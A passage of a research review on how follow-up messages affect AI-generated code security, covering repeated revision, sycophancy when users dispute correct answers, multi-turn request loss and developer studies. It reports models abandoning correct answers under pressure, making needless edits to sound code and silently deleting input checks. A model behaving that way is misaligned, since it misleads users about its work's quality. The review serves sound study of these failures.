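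The average secure share rose from 70.74% to 76.74% after the first round, 78.40% after the second and 79.43% after the third, so the first round accounted for 6.00 of the 8.69 points gained. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B improved the most, from 72.86% to 84.47%, and OpenCoder 8B improved the least, from 68.30% to 72.51%.

Datta and colleagues report repairs and regressions as shares of all programs, so their figures need converting to fit the formula. In its first round, Qwen repaired nearly 8% of all programs and broke fewer than 1%. Since 27.14% of its programs were initially flawed, it repaired about 29% of the flawed ones and broke fewer than 1.4% of the sound ones. At that repair rate, the round would have increased the number of flawed programs only if Qwen had broken more than about 11% of the sound ones.

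The gains shrank faster than they would have at constant rates. The net gain was about 21% of the remaining flawed programs in the first round, 7% in the second and 5% in the third. Regressions also rose slightly, to between 1% and 2% of all programs.

These results provide little evidence about how well a chatbot checks its work unaided, because the models received the detector's findings and the same detector then graded their revisions, so a superficial rewrite could count as a repair. The study did not test whether the revised programs still worked. It also graded any reply that wasn't complete code as insecure, and only the revision requests asked for nothing but code. Some of the first-round gain may therefore come from more replies being complete code. Other prompting techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not significantly improve on the first answers.

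### Ten rounds without human review

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that had passed both scanners and expert review. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row under four kinds of request, which asked for more speed, more features, more security or better code. No person reviewed the code between rounds, which the researchers intended as a worst case.

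They found 387 distinct flaws across the four kinds of request: 158 after requests for features, 124 for speed, 67 for general improvement and 38 for security. Even the requests for security led to nearly four flaws per program over ten rounds.

Eight of the 38 flaws were cryptographic. GPT-4o replaced standard library calls with its own versions or called the library incorrectly. It also added layers of encryption or validation that worked poorly together, and introduced outdated ciphers and custom password hashing. Some of these changes would look like improvements to a user who had just asked for more security.

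The original programs had no known flaws, so the reported 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds must be relative to an early revision. Shukla and colleagues also report that 27% of the security rounds were a net improvement, mostly in rounds one to three. A first revision can't remove known flaws from a program that has none, so they must have counted added safeguards, such as extra input checks, as improvements in at least some of those rounds.

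They recommend at most three rounds before a human review. Flaw counts differed significantly between rounds one to three and rounds eight to ten, but not between neighbouring rounds. The data therefore don't show a threshold at three, and the limit is a cautious choice.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a larger version with 24 Python and Java programs that had built-in defences and tests. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of chains, the scanner Semgrep flagged more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The rate was 28.6% when every request asked for stronger security, but that figure is approximate at best, since six of the 24 chains would be 25% and seven would be 29.2%.

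A chatbot that rarely makes mistakes could still produce a rate like this. If each round had a 3.3% chance of making a program worse, and no later round repaired the damage, 28.6% of programs would be worse after ten rounds. A user who ran one check would rarely notice a problem. The figure leaves out how many programs improved.

Newer models did better, but how much better is uncertain because their figures cover only critical and high-severity flaws, while the GPT-4o figures cover every severity. The share of chains that ended worse was 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

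Chen and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code and then rewrites it. With GPT-5 Nano, this made almost no difference. The code ended worse in 11.5% of chains, the same as without any safeguard. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 look for weakened defences that Semgrep can't detect. It found more of these at the end than at the start in 10 of the 96 Self-Refine chains, compared with 12 of the 96 unprotected ones.

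Rejecting every revision that raised a new Semgrep warning stopped the visible decline, but hidden decline appeared in 20 chains instead of 12. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to make bolder changes. That explanation is doubtful, because the difference could be chance and it vanished when they added functional tests to the scan. Still, the scan clearly did nothing to prevent the hidden decline. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted the function that checked user input, and neither of two scanners flagged the change. The team's own system lists such defences beforehand and rejects revisions that remove them. With that system, hidden decline appeared in only two chains.

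### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the starting code. At Qwen's first-round rates in the Reflexion study, a collection that is 73% secure would gain about 7 points, while one that is entirely secure would lose 1.4 points. But the starting code can't explain all of the difference, because at those rates about 95% of a set of initially secure programs would be secure after ten rounds, a much higher share than with GPT-4o.

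The hints probably account for much of the rest. In the Reflexion study, if a model introduced a flaw that the detector could recognise, the next message reported it. GPT-4o got no such reports in the ten-round studies, so a mistake in round two could go unnoticed while later rounds built on it.

Differences in grading also widened the gap between the two studies' results. The models in the Reflexion study worked to satisfy the same detector that scored them, which favours repairs over regressions. Shukla and colleagues used three scanners and manual review, and GPT-4o saw none of the findings, so it got no credit for satisfying a particular tool. The reviewers could also find mistakes that no scanner rule covers.

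Users who keep asking for improvements without a rule for when to stop will usually get changes, whether or not anything needs changing. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) documents this for coding agents that were repeatedly asked to tidy up sound code. No model declined in the first turns, and even the most restrained one made changes totalling about eight times the size of the original code before it stopped. Agents that had recognised the work as finished started editing again when the user kept asking.

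Datta and colleagues recommend running one round by default, continuing only with programs that the detector still flags, and stopping when the gains fade or regressions become nearly as common as repairs. Leaving unflagged programs alone removes most of the term sq from the formula, but flaws that the detector missed stay unrepaired. A user with no scanner can't follow this rule because they don't know which programs to leave alone.

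### Feedback from outside the conversation

In *SOSecure*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025) tested how much it helps to give the model material it didn't produce itself. They collected Stack Overflow answers with comments that mention security. For each program to check, their system finds answers containing similar code, passes them to the model with their comments, and asks it to review the program and fix any flaws. Using GPT-4o mini, they compared this request with three other review requests. The table shows the share of flawed programs that each request fixed, with the number of flawed programs calculated from the percentages where necessary.

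| What the review request included | SALLM tasks (53 flawed) | LLMSecEval tasks (23 flawed) | Real chatbot conversations (240 flawed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the code | 49.1% | 56.5% | 37.5% |
| The CWE number of the flaw | 58.5% | 69.6% | 45.8% |
| The CWE number and a description | 60.4% | 69.6% | 63.3% |
| Stack Overflow answers and comments | 71.7% | 91.3% | 96.7% |

Even the bare request fixed between a third and just over half of the flawed programs, far more than the general requests seem to have achieved with GPT-3.5 in 2024.

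In the real conversations, the advantage of the Stack Overflow material came mostly from one kind of flaw, code injection (CWE-94), which accounted for 188 of the 240 programs. The chatbot fixed all 188 when given the Stack Overflow material, 68 after the bare request, and 66 when given the CWE number. In the other 52 programs, the CWE number worked as well as the Stack Overflow material, with 44 fixes each, against 22 for the bare request.

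Many of the 188 programs seem to have run the web framework Flask in debug mode, which can let a visitor run code on the server. The label "code injection" gives little clue that `debug=True` is the problem. In one example, the retrieved comment praised the debugger as extremely useful, but GPT-4o mini still switched it off. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge already, and the comment may have helped only by pointing it to the right line, as a specific follow-up would.

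Mukherjee and Hellendoorn also had the model review sound programs. With the Stack Overflow material, it introduced no new flaws into the 47 sound programs in the first two collections, but the sample is small enough that the true rate of new flaws could still be as high as about 6%.

CodeQL graded all of these fixes, but it can miss a flaw that remains. In one of the study's examples, a web program ran whatever command a visitor sent. The revised version no longer passed the command through the system's command shell, so CodeQL stopped flagging it, but visitors could still run any program they named. Another revision in the study repaired the flaw by limiting visitors to a fixed list of commands.

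### When the user disputes a correct answer

A follow-up can also be an objection, and the objection may be wrong. For example, a chatbot might correctly recommend GCM, and the programmer might reply that CBC is just as good. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give way to the user whether or not the user is right.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three models from 2024 a total of 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions, then objected to the answers. The weakest of the four kinds of objection was a plain contradiction, and the others added in turn a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation. The answer changed between right and wrong in 58.19% of cases. It went from wrong to right in 43.52%, which the paper calls progressive sycophancy, and from right to wrong in 14.66%, which it calls regressive.

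These two directions match the repairs and regressions in the code studies. Adding them together hides the difference between a model that accepts correction and one that abandons good answers. A programmer who objects to a constant salt, for example, wants the chatbot to change its answer. Like the Reflexion figures, the two percentages are shares of all cases, so they also depend on how many answers were right at the start.

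In September 2026, two teams published more detailed criticisms of the test. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated it on 400 of its questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, using the strongest objections. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 answers counted as sycophantic, but only 40 of the same answers did with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers read the 20 of those 40 that their own, more detailed method had cleared. In nine, the model had properly corrected a wrong answer. In the other eleven, it had kept its correct answer, but the grader had marked the reply wrong because of its wording or format. Gemini had counted only 19 changes from right to wrong, so at most eight of those were real, or 2% of the 400 questions.

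Fanous and colleagues reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the weaker early objections also named a specific answer, while the weaker late ones didn't. They added a late objection that names an answer and tested three small open models. Naming an answer raised the rate at which the models followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 points. With that difference in wording removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

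When the follow-up named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 43.5% of its right answers, up from 18.5%, and corrected 77.8% of its wrong ones, up from 12.1%. A pointed follow-up about code, such as asking whether the constant salt on line 6 is a risk, also names a suspected answer. If chatbots respond to code similarly, such questions would bring more repairs when the suspicion is right and more regressions when it is wrong. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers always report corrected and abandoned answers separately.

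A model may also change its answer simply because it is answering a second time, regardless of the objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore compares a confident objection with a neutral request for a final answer. In one example, the model kept its verdict after the neutral request but reversed it when the user added that they were fairly confident the verdict was wrong.

Recent models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), when the user replied "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers (71%), GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133 (23%) and Gemini 3 Pro 14 of 169 (8%). Instructions can reduce sycophancy. In Pulipaka and colleagues' own test, which used longer everyday conversations, telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its rate of sycophantic conversations from 27.4% to 3.1%.

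### What is known about disputed security answers

No published study appears to have tested how chatbots respond when users dispute correct answers to security questions, and results from mathematics and medicine may not apply. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models changed correct answers less often in mathematics than in law or moral disputes. Many security questions have a definite answer, as mathematics problems do, but others depend on circumstances, such as whether CBC is acceptable for a particular file. Chatbots might well abandon correct answers more easily on the second kind.

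When Mukherjee and Hellendoorn included a CWE number in their requests, they named a type of flaw for every program, even the sound ones, so they in effect told the chatbot that sound programs were flawed. Judging by the reported rates, GPT-4o mini introduced a new flaw into two of the 47 sound programs (4%) after such a request. However, CodeQL would not have flagged changes that were unnecessary but introduced no flaw.

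*Secure Coding with AI* (2025) describes a C++ function that handled memory safely but triggered a false warning. Every model tested changed the function instead of confirming that it was sound. When the researchers looked again at a case of this kind in September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no unnecessary changes. These are single examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

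Being told that code is safe or vulnerable can also sway a model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how models weigh scanner reports when auditing code, describes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added cues to C and C++ functions. Some of the cues stated that an earlier analysis had marked the function safe or vulnerable. The cues swayed all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they reported a flaw, and did little to help them tell flawed code from sound code. If a user's objection works the same way, it would raise both r and q, and whether it helped would depend on how good the code was to begin with.

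When a chatbot wrongly agrees with an objection, the programmer still decides whether to change the code, but an agent that can edit files may already have changed it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents by falsely accusing them of mistakes in correct work, and scores the resulting files instead of the wording of the reply.

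## Conversations in which the request changes from message to message

In the previous section, programmers checked or objected to an answer to get a better one, but the task stayed the same. Programmers also use follow-ups to build a program in stages, asking for a basic version and then for a new feature, a changed requirement or tidier code. The chatbot can introduce a flaw or remove an earlier protection when it responds to any of these requests, even if nobody mentions security.

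### One request told in three messages

The main evidence on security comes from MT-Sec, a benchmark that Rawal and colleagues published in October 2025. They took 792 single-message requests from two existing collections, covering 27 types of weakness and six programming languages. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each request as three conversations of three messages, one for each kind of change (expansion, editing and refactoring), making 2,376 conversations in total.

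One of the original requests is for a function that runs a system command chosen by the user, with its arguments. In the expansion version, the user first asks for commands without arguments, then with one argument, then with any number. In the editing version, the user asks for a fixed command in the first two messages, then changes their mind and asks to choose the command. In the refactoring version, the user asks the chatbot to split the code into smaller functions.

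Three security experts reviewed the conversations. For 93.1% of them, at least two experts agreed that the conversation contained everything the tests required, and the team rewrote those that failed the review. The team then ran the original tests on the code as it stood after the third message. The table shows how often six of the 32 models produced code that was both correct and secure.

| Model | One message | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring | Average of the three |
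| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1% | 30.9% | 36.4% | 42.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 26.1% | 37.0% | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 19.3% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 17.7% |

Rawal and colleagues summarise the loss as 20–27% in relative terms. GPT-5's score fell from 51.4% to an average of 39.7%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points, or 23% of its initial score. Expansion lowered its score by 16.5 points, or 32%.

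Most of the lost answers no longer worked. The share of GPT-5's answers that worked but were insecure changed little, from 10.9% with one message to 11.9% under expansion, 14.1% under editing and 10.5% under refactoring. But programmers tend to throw away code that doesn't work, so their risk depends on the share of working programs that are insecure. For GPT-5, that share rose from 17.5% with one message (10.9% of all answers, out of the 62.3% that worked) to about 25% under expansion and 26% under editing.

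Two details of the set-up may exaggerate the loss. The reasoning models, including GPT-5, ran at low effort. For expansion, Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three replies before testing it. If a model repeated its whole program each time, the joined file could define the same function twice, which Go and Rust don't allow. The researchers don't report whether this happened. Duplicate functions can't explain the losses under editing, where they didn't join the replies.

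In one example of a lost protection, Qwen3 8B had to write a function that signs messages, accepts only secure hash algorithms and raises an error for any other. It succeeded when the request came in a single message. In the editing version, the first two messages asked for SHA-256 only, and the third let the caller choose the algorithm but again required an error for insecure ones. The model then wrote one list of supported algorithms that included insecure ones, and accepted anything on it. With reasoning switched on, it made separate lists of supported and secure algorithms and passed.

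### Why length isn't the explanation

A conversation gives the model more text to read than a single request, and models sometimes do worse with longer inputs. To test whether length alone lowers scores, Rawal and colleagues kept three messages but replaced the first two with requests from unrelated tasks. On the larger part of the benchmark, o4-mini scored 56.8% with one message, 58% after the unrelated messages and 38.7% under expansion. The conversations with unrelated messages were about twice as long as the expansion ones. Results for five other models were mostly similar. Qwen3 8B lost 6 points after unrelated messages, half of what it lost under expansion, so length may matter for small models. All of these conversations were at most a few hundred words long, so the test can't rule out an effect of length in much longer sessions.

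Another control put all three expansion messages into a single request ("First, do" this, then that).

| Model | Original request | Three steps in one message | Three separate messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

The more complicated wording lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, and splitting it over separate messages lowered them by another 11 to 13. The main difference between the last two columns is that the model has to work with its own earlier replies when the request is split. In a small trial with 50 tasks, scores were lower still in longer expansion conversations. O4-mini's score fell from 54% with one message to 48% with three and 38% with ten.

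### Where to put a security reminder

Each task in MT-Sec comes with a short security policy that describes the likely flaw and how to avoid it, which is much more specific than a request for "secure" code. Rawal and colleagues tried adding the policy at different points in the expansion conversations.

| Model | One message, no policy | Three messages, no policy | Policy in first message | Policy in last message | Policy in every message |
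| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 49.4% | 30.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 26.7% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 26.0% | 28.9% | 25.5% | 28.5% |

Putting the policy in the last message worked best for the three OpenAI models, but not for DeepSeek-V3. Many of the differences between placements are only a point or two, so the ranking is uncertain. The drop from the first column is much clearer, because even the best placement left every model at least 10 points below its score from one message with no policy.

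Repeating the policy can lead a model to break correct code. In one conversation, o4-mini began with a correct list of secure hash algorithms. When the second message repeated the policy, the model rewrote that part to load algorithms by name, and by the third message the list included a name that didn't exist, so the program crashed. This resembles the needless changes that models make when users keep asking for improvements.

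### Agents and partial edits

Given a single message, GPT-5 did about as well inside three coding agents (Aider, Codex and OpenHands) as it did alone, with 50% to 53% of its answers both correct and secure. Under expansion, the agents fell to between 25.7% and 29.0%, below the 34.9% that GPT-5 reached alone. Aider fell by 27.3 percentage points, losing more than half of its correct and secure answers. The test approved every action automatically. Some failures came from agents creating the wrong files or misusing tools, which a person reviewing their actions might have stopped.

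Many code editors ask the model only for the changed lines. When Rawal and colleagues asked for only these lines in the editing conversations, all six models they tested produced fewer programs that were both correct and secure. GPT-4o's share of such programs fell from 40.1% to 29.1%, while o3's fell by only about 2 points. Code that worked but was insecure became more common for all six, rising from 16.0% to 19.8% for GPT-4o.

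### The same loss outside security

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a larger loss in a harsher test. Each message in MT-Sec is a request that the model can complete, but in this test the early messages don't contain enough information to answer. One school maths problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later messages give how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message.

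Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing Python functions and database queries, and ran each conversation ten times. Scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms when the models received a request in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. GPT-4.1 solved 96.6% of the Python tasks from a complete request and 72.6% from the pieces, and its database score fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. Giving the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message kept 95.1% of the original score, so splitting the requests hadn't lost much information.

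The models could often still solve the task on a good run. Scores near the top of the ten runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with two models, scores fell with as few as two messages. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed missing details, wrote a full solution too early and then built on it when the real details arrived. Translation scores did not fall, because a model can translate two new sentences without revising the earlier ones, whereas a new requirement for a program often requires changes to existing code.

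### Unreliable models or misunderstood users

Laban and colleagues treat the problem mainly as unreliability in the models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users say and what models take them to mean. They split the chance of a given answer R, after a conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C),

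where the sum runs over the things I that the user might want. The first factor is how well the model does a task once it knows what the task is, and the second is how well it works out the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the second one fails. Training rewards models for giving a helpful answer straight away, so they guess what a typical user would want. If the user then supplies another detail without objecting, the model takes this as approval of its guess.

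To address the second factor, they put another model, a mediator, between the user and the chatbot to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. GPT-5.2's average on four tasks had fallen from about 91% to 48.5%, and the mediator brought it back to 72.6%. On Python tasks, it had fallen from 83.2% to 39.4%, and the mediator brought it back to 69.1%. Tools that store and retrieve facts from the conversation helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, one of them raised the average from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

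The results are better evidence for the mediator than for the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues argue that users leave out information the model can't recover. That may be true of real users, but in this test every detail has arrived by the last message, and a plain list of those details works nearly as well as the original request. For maths problems, the mediator is also instructed to collect the user's numbers while "ignoring AI responses", and the chatbot then receives the rewritten request without the old conversation. Much of the gain may come from removing the chatbot's earlier wrong answers, which Laban and colleagues also blame for the problem.

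The two teams disagree more sharply about how to close the gap. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training can't do it on their own. That claim looks too strong, because *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that closed 75–100% of the gap on maths problems, though the smallest model's single-message performance fell somewhat.

### Restating the requirements

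A user can do some of the mediator's work by repeating every requirement in the last message. Laban and colleagues tested this with two models and also tried repeating all earlier details in every message.

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread over several messages | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Spread out, all repeated in every message | 61.8% | 65.3% |
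| Spread out, then all repeated in the last message | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One list in a new conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The last two rows differ mainly in whether the old conversation is still there, and removing it added another 14 to 18 points. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new conversation. The user should read the summary first, since it may include the chatbot's own guesses. For chatbots that look up documents before answering, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that consolidating the conversation could close the whole gap with some search methods.

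Neither study tested this advice on security. The nearest evidence is the MT-Sec control that put three steps into one message, where o4-mini scored 51.8% instead of 38.7%. A programmer could also put all the steps into one message and include the protections.

Restating requirements helps less when new requirements conflict with the existing code. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 542 Python tasks through eight messages each and reran the original tests after every message. Depending on the model, the code for 40% to 73% of tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. Reviewers examined 384 failures and attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21.1% to the model losing track of something.

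The most common failure (28.6%) was a new check that rejected valid input. This matters for security because input checks are a standard protection. The second message in every conversation asked for them, and this request cut GPT-4o's test score from 90.2% to 79.9%.

Ma and colleagues tried adding a recap of earlier requirements to each message, but the only remedy that helped all six models was to rerun the old tests after each reply and, if the new code did worse, go back to the last working version and ask once more. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%, though the score came from the same tests that guided the retries. Ordinary tests miss a dropped nonce or salt, so a programmer who wants to keep those protections has to test for them too.

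### What scripted users leave out

Scripted conversations let researchers pose the same task in one message or spread over several, and grade both versions with the same tests. The studies can therefore show that spreading out a request causes the loss in performance, but they are a poor guide to how large that loss is for real users.

Laban and colleagues think simulated conversations underestimate how much reliability drops in real ones, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and never misunderstands, gives up or wants something impossible. But simulations could also overestimate the drop. The simulated user doesn't correct the model's wrong guesses, and GPT-4o wrote the MT-Sec messages before the tested model had answered anything. A real programmer runs the code after the first message and complains if it fails. These complaints would presumably lead to fixes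 for broken functions more often than for missing protections, which the programmer can't see.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used medical questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. The study had no single-message version for comparison, so the later questions may have been harder.

### Newer models

Newer models have improved most in code. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated their test in early 2026 and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

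Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations more realistic by having the user also revise details and switch tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths but only from 86% to 80% on software repair, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer repair task. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same tasks, and Tack and colleagues say it often used up its allowance of tool calls.

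In the most recent test, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user proposed a new name for a function and then either accepted or rejected the idea. The table shows how many of 100 Python tasks four recent models solved.

| Model | One message | Spread over messages | With two clarifying questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
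| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 88 | 58 | 88 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 | 99 | 68 | 44 | 94 |

Merely spreading the request over several messages now barely lowers three of these models' scores in Python. It still lowers scores on database queries, where GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43%. The other columns are erratic. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 30 fewer tasks when the user asked two questions that changed nothing, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. Gemini's 44 may look worse than it is, because a program that kept the old function name alongside the new one counted as a failure.

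Across all four kinds of task and ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected idea. For example, a programmer might ask whether to switch off certificate checks for now and then decide against it, and a model that makes this error would write code with the checks off. Models may handle a suggestion with security consequences differently from a suggestion to rename a function, which has none. No published study appears to have tested this, or to have rerun MT-Sec on models from 2026.

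Averages can also hide changes in individual programs. *SpecPath* (2026) gave coding agents the same final specification either directly or through a series of revisions. Average accuracy was nearly the same, yet in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one series of revisions. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, since an agent tested on several series has several chances to fail.

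## What programmers do with the answers

In most experiments on follow-up messages so far, researchers wrote the messages, and some of them already knew which line was flawed. A programmer at work has to decide whether to send a follow-up, what to ask, and what to do with the reply. In studies of people using AI assistants, few participants asked about security, and many thought their insecure code was secure.

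### An early experiment with Codex

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with room for a security mistake. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, which continued the text they typed and wasn't a chatbot. The other 14 had no assistant, and both groups could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and about one in seven wrote code professionally. The table shows how many solutions were secure, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

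| Task | With the assistant | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

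On the encryption task, participants with the assistant were more likely to use a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps letters, and less likely to protect the message against tampering. The assistant gave one participant code that used EAX mode, which produces a tag for detecting tampering. The code didn't return the tag, so the participant thought it wasn't needed and submitted the code without it.

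Perry and colleagues conclude that the assistant led people to write significantly less secure code, a slightly stronger claim than their analysis supports. Some raw comparisons were significant. For example, 36% of the assistant group's database solutions were open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the other group's. But after the researchers allowed for security courses, student status and years of programming, the overall effect narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.056). None of the effects on individual tasks was significant after they corrected for running several tests.

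On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it. Among participants with the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code. The gap was similar on the signing task (1.0 against 3.53), but only one participant with the assistant signed the message securely, so the 1.0 is apparently one person's rating. The survey came after the tasks, and prior knowledge of secure coding may explain both the lower trust and the better code.

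The results on prompting are also correlations. Participants who specified the task, wrote function headers for the assistant to complete, or had it write small helper functions tended to get more secure code. Those who often fed its output back as the next prompt tended to do worse. Among people who changed the temperature setting, 20% wrote insecure encryption code, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. About half never changed it. Perry and colleagues suggest that the setting itself may matter, but also that people comfortable with programming tools may both adjust the settings and write safer code. Only 1% of the prompts mentioned security, and they seem to have come from two people.

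### Free and paid Gemini

Codex is now very old, and a larger experiment with newer assistants didn't find the same harm. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork to build part of a web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another the paid version, and the third worked without AI. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then scored each program from 0 to 5, with one point for avoiding each of four common web flaws and one for storing passwords properly.

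The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and developers trusted the paid version no more than the free one. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for breaking the rules about which AI tools to use, and this may have made the groups less comparable.

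Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues plausibly conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience, but this finding doesn't show that experienced developers benefited more from Gemini than beginners did.

### Two security tasks with and without Copilot

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the cryptography questions. The same team had tested GPT-4 without developers in 2023, but this time they recruited 44 professional Java developers through the website Freelancer. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. Copilot completes code in the editor and answers questions in a chat window. Half the developers used it for the first task and half for the second, and the order of the tasks also varied.

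The developers had two hours to complete two tasks and could search the web. One task was to open a secure connection to a server using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The other was to write the part of a desktop program that gets a user's permission, through Google's OAuth service, to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. The researchers said they would evaluate both correctness and security.

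Two reviewers then checked every working or nearly working program for misuses. In the table, the numbers of developers who agreed their solution was secure come from the reported percentages.

| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, no AI | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
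| Programs without a misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who agreed their solution was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Developers who said it was not | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With Copilot, developers produced twice as many working versions of the harder program, the Gmail one, but all of them were insecure. The misuse rate was 100% with or without Copilot. A program that doesn't work is unlikely to reach users, so faster development could put more insecure code into use even if the misuse rate stays the same.

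The individual misuses were also similar with and without Copilot. None of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. Eighteen developers with Copilot and 19 without it either chose an outdated version of the protocol or didn't specify one. One with Copilot and two without it accepted every certificate. None of the Gmail programs included the `state` value or PKCE, a safeguard that ties the end of the authorization process to the program that started it. Two developers without Copilot and none with it sent Gmail data over an unencrypted connection.

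The strict rule on protocol versions counts an unspecified version as a misuse even when Java's default is sound. But under a looser rule, the connection programs would still contain misuses, because they all lacked the name check.

Overconfidence was about equally common with and without Copilot. Developers agreed that their solution was secure for 31 of the 44 tasks they did with Copilot and 31 of the 44 they did alone. This doesn't fit Perry and colleagues' finding that an AI assistant made people more confident. Fewer developers recognised that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot (3 versus 8), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

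### The follow-up most developers didn't send

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two both rated their familiarity with security highly, and each sent a general follow-up.

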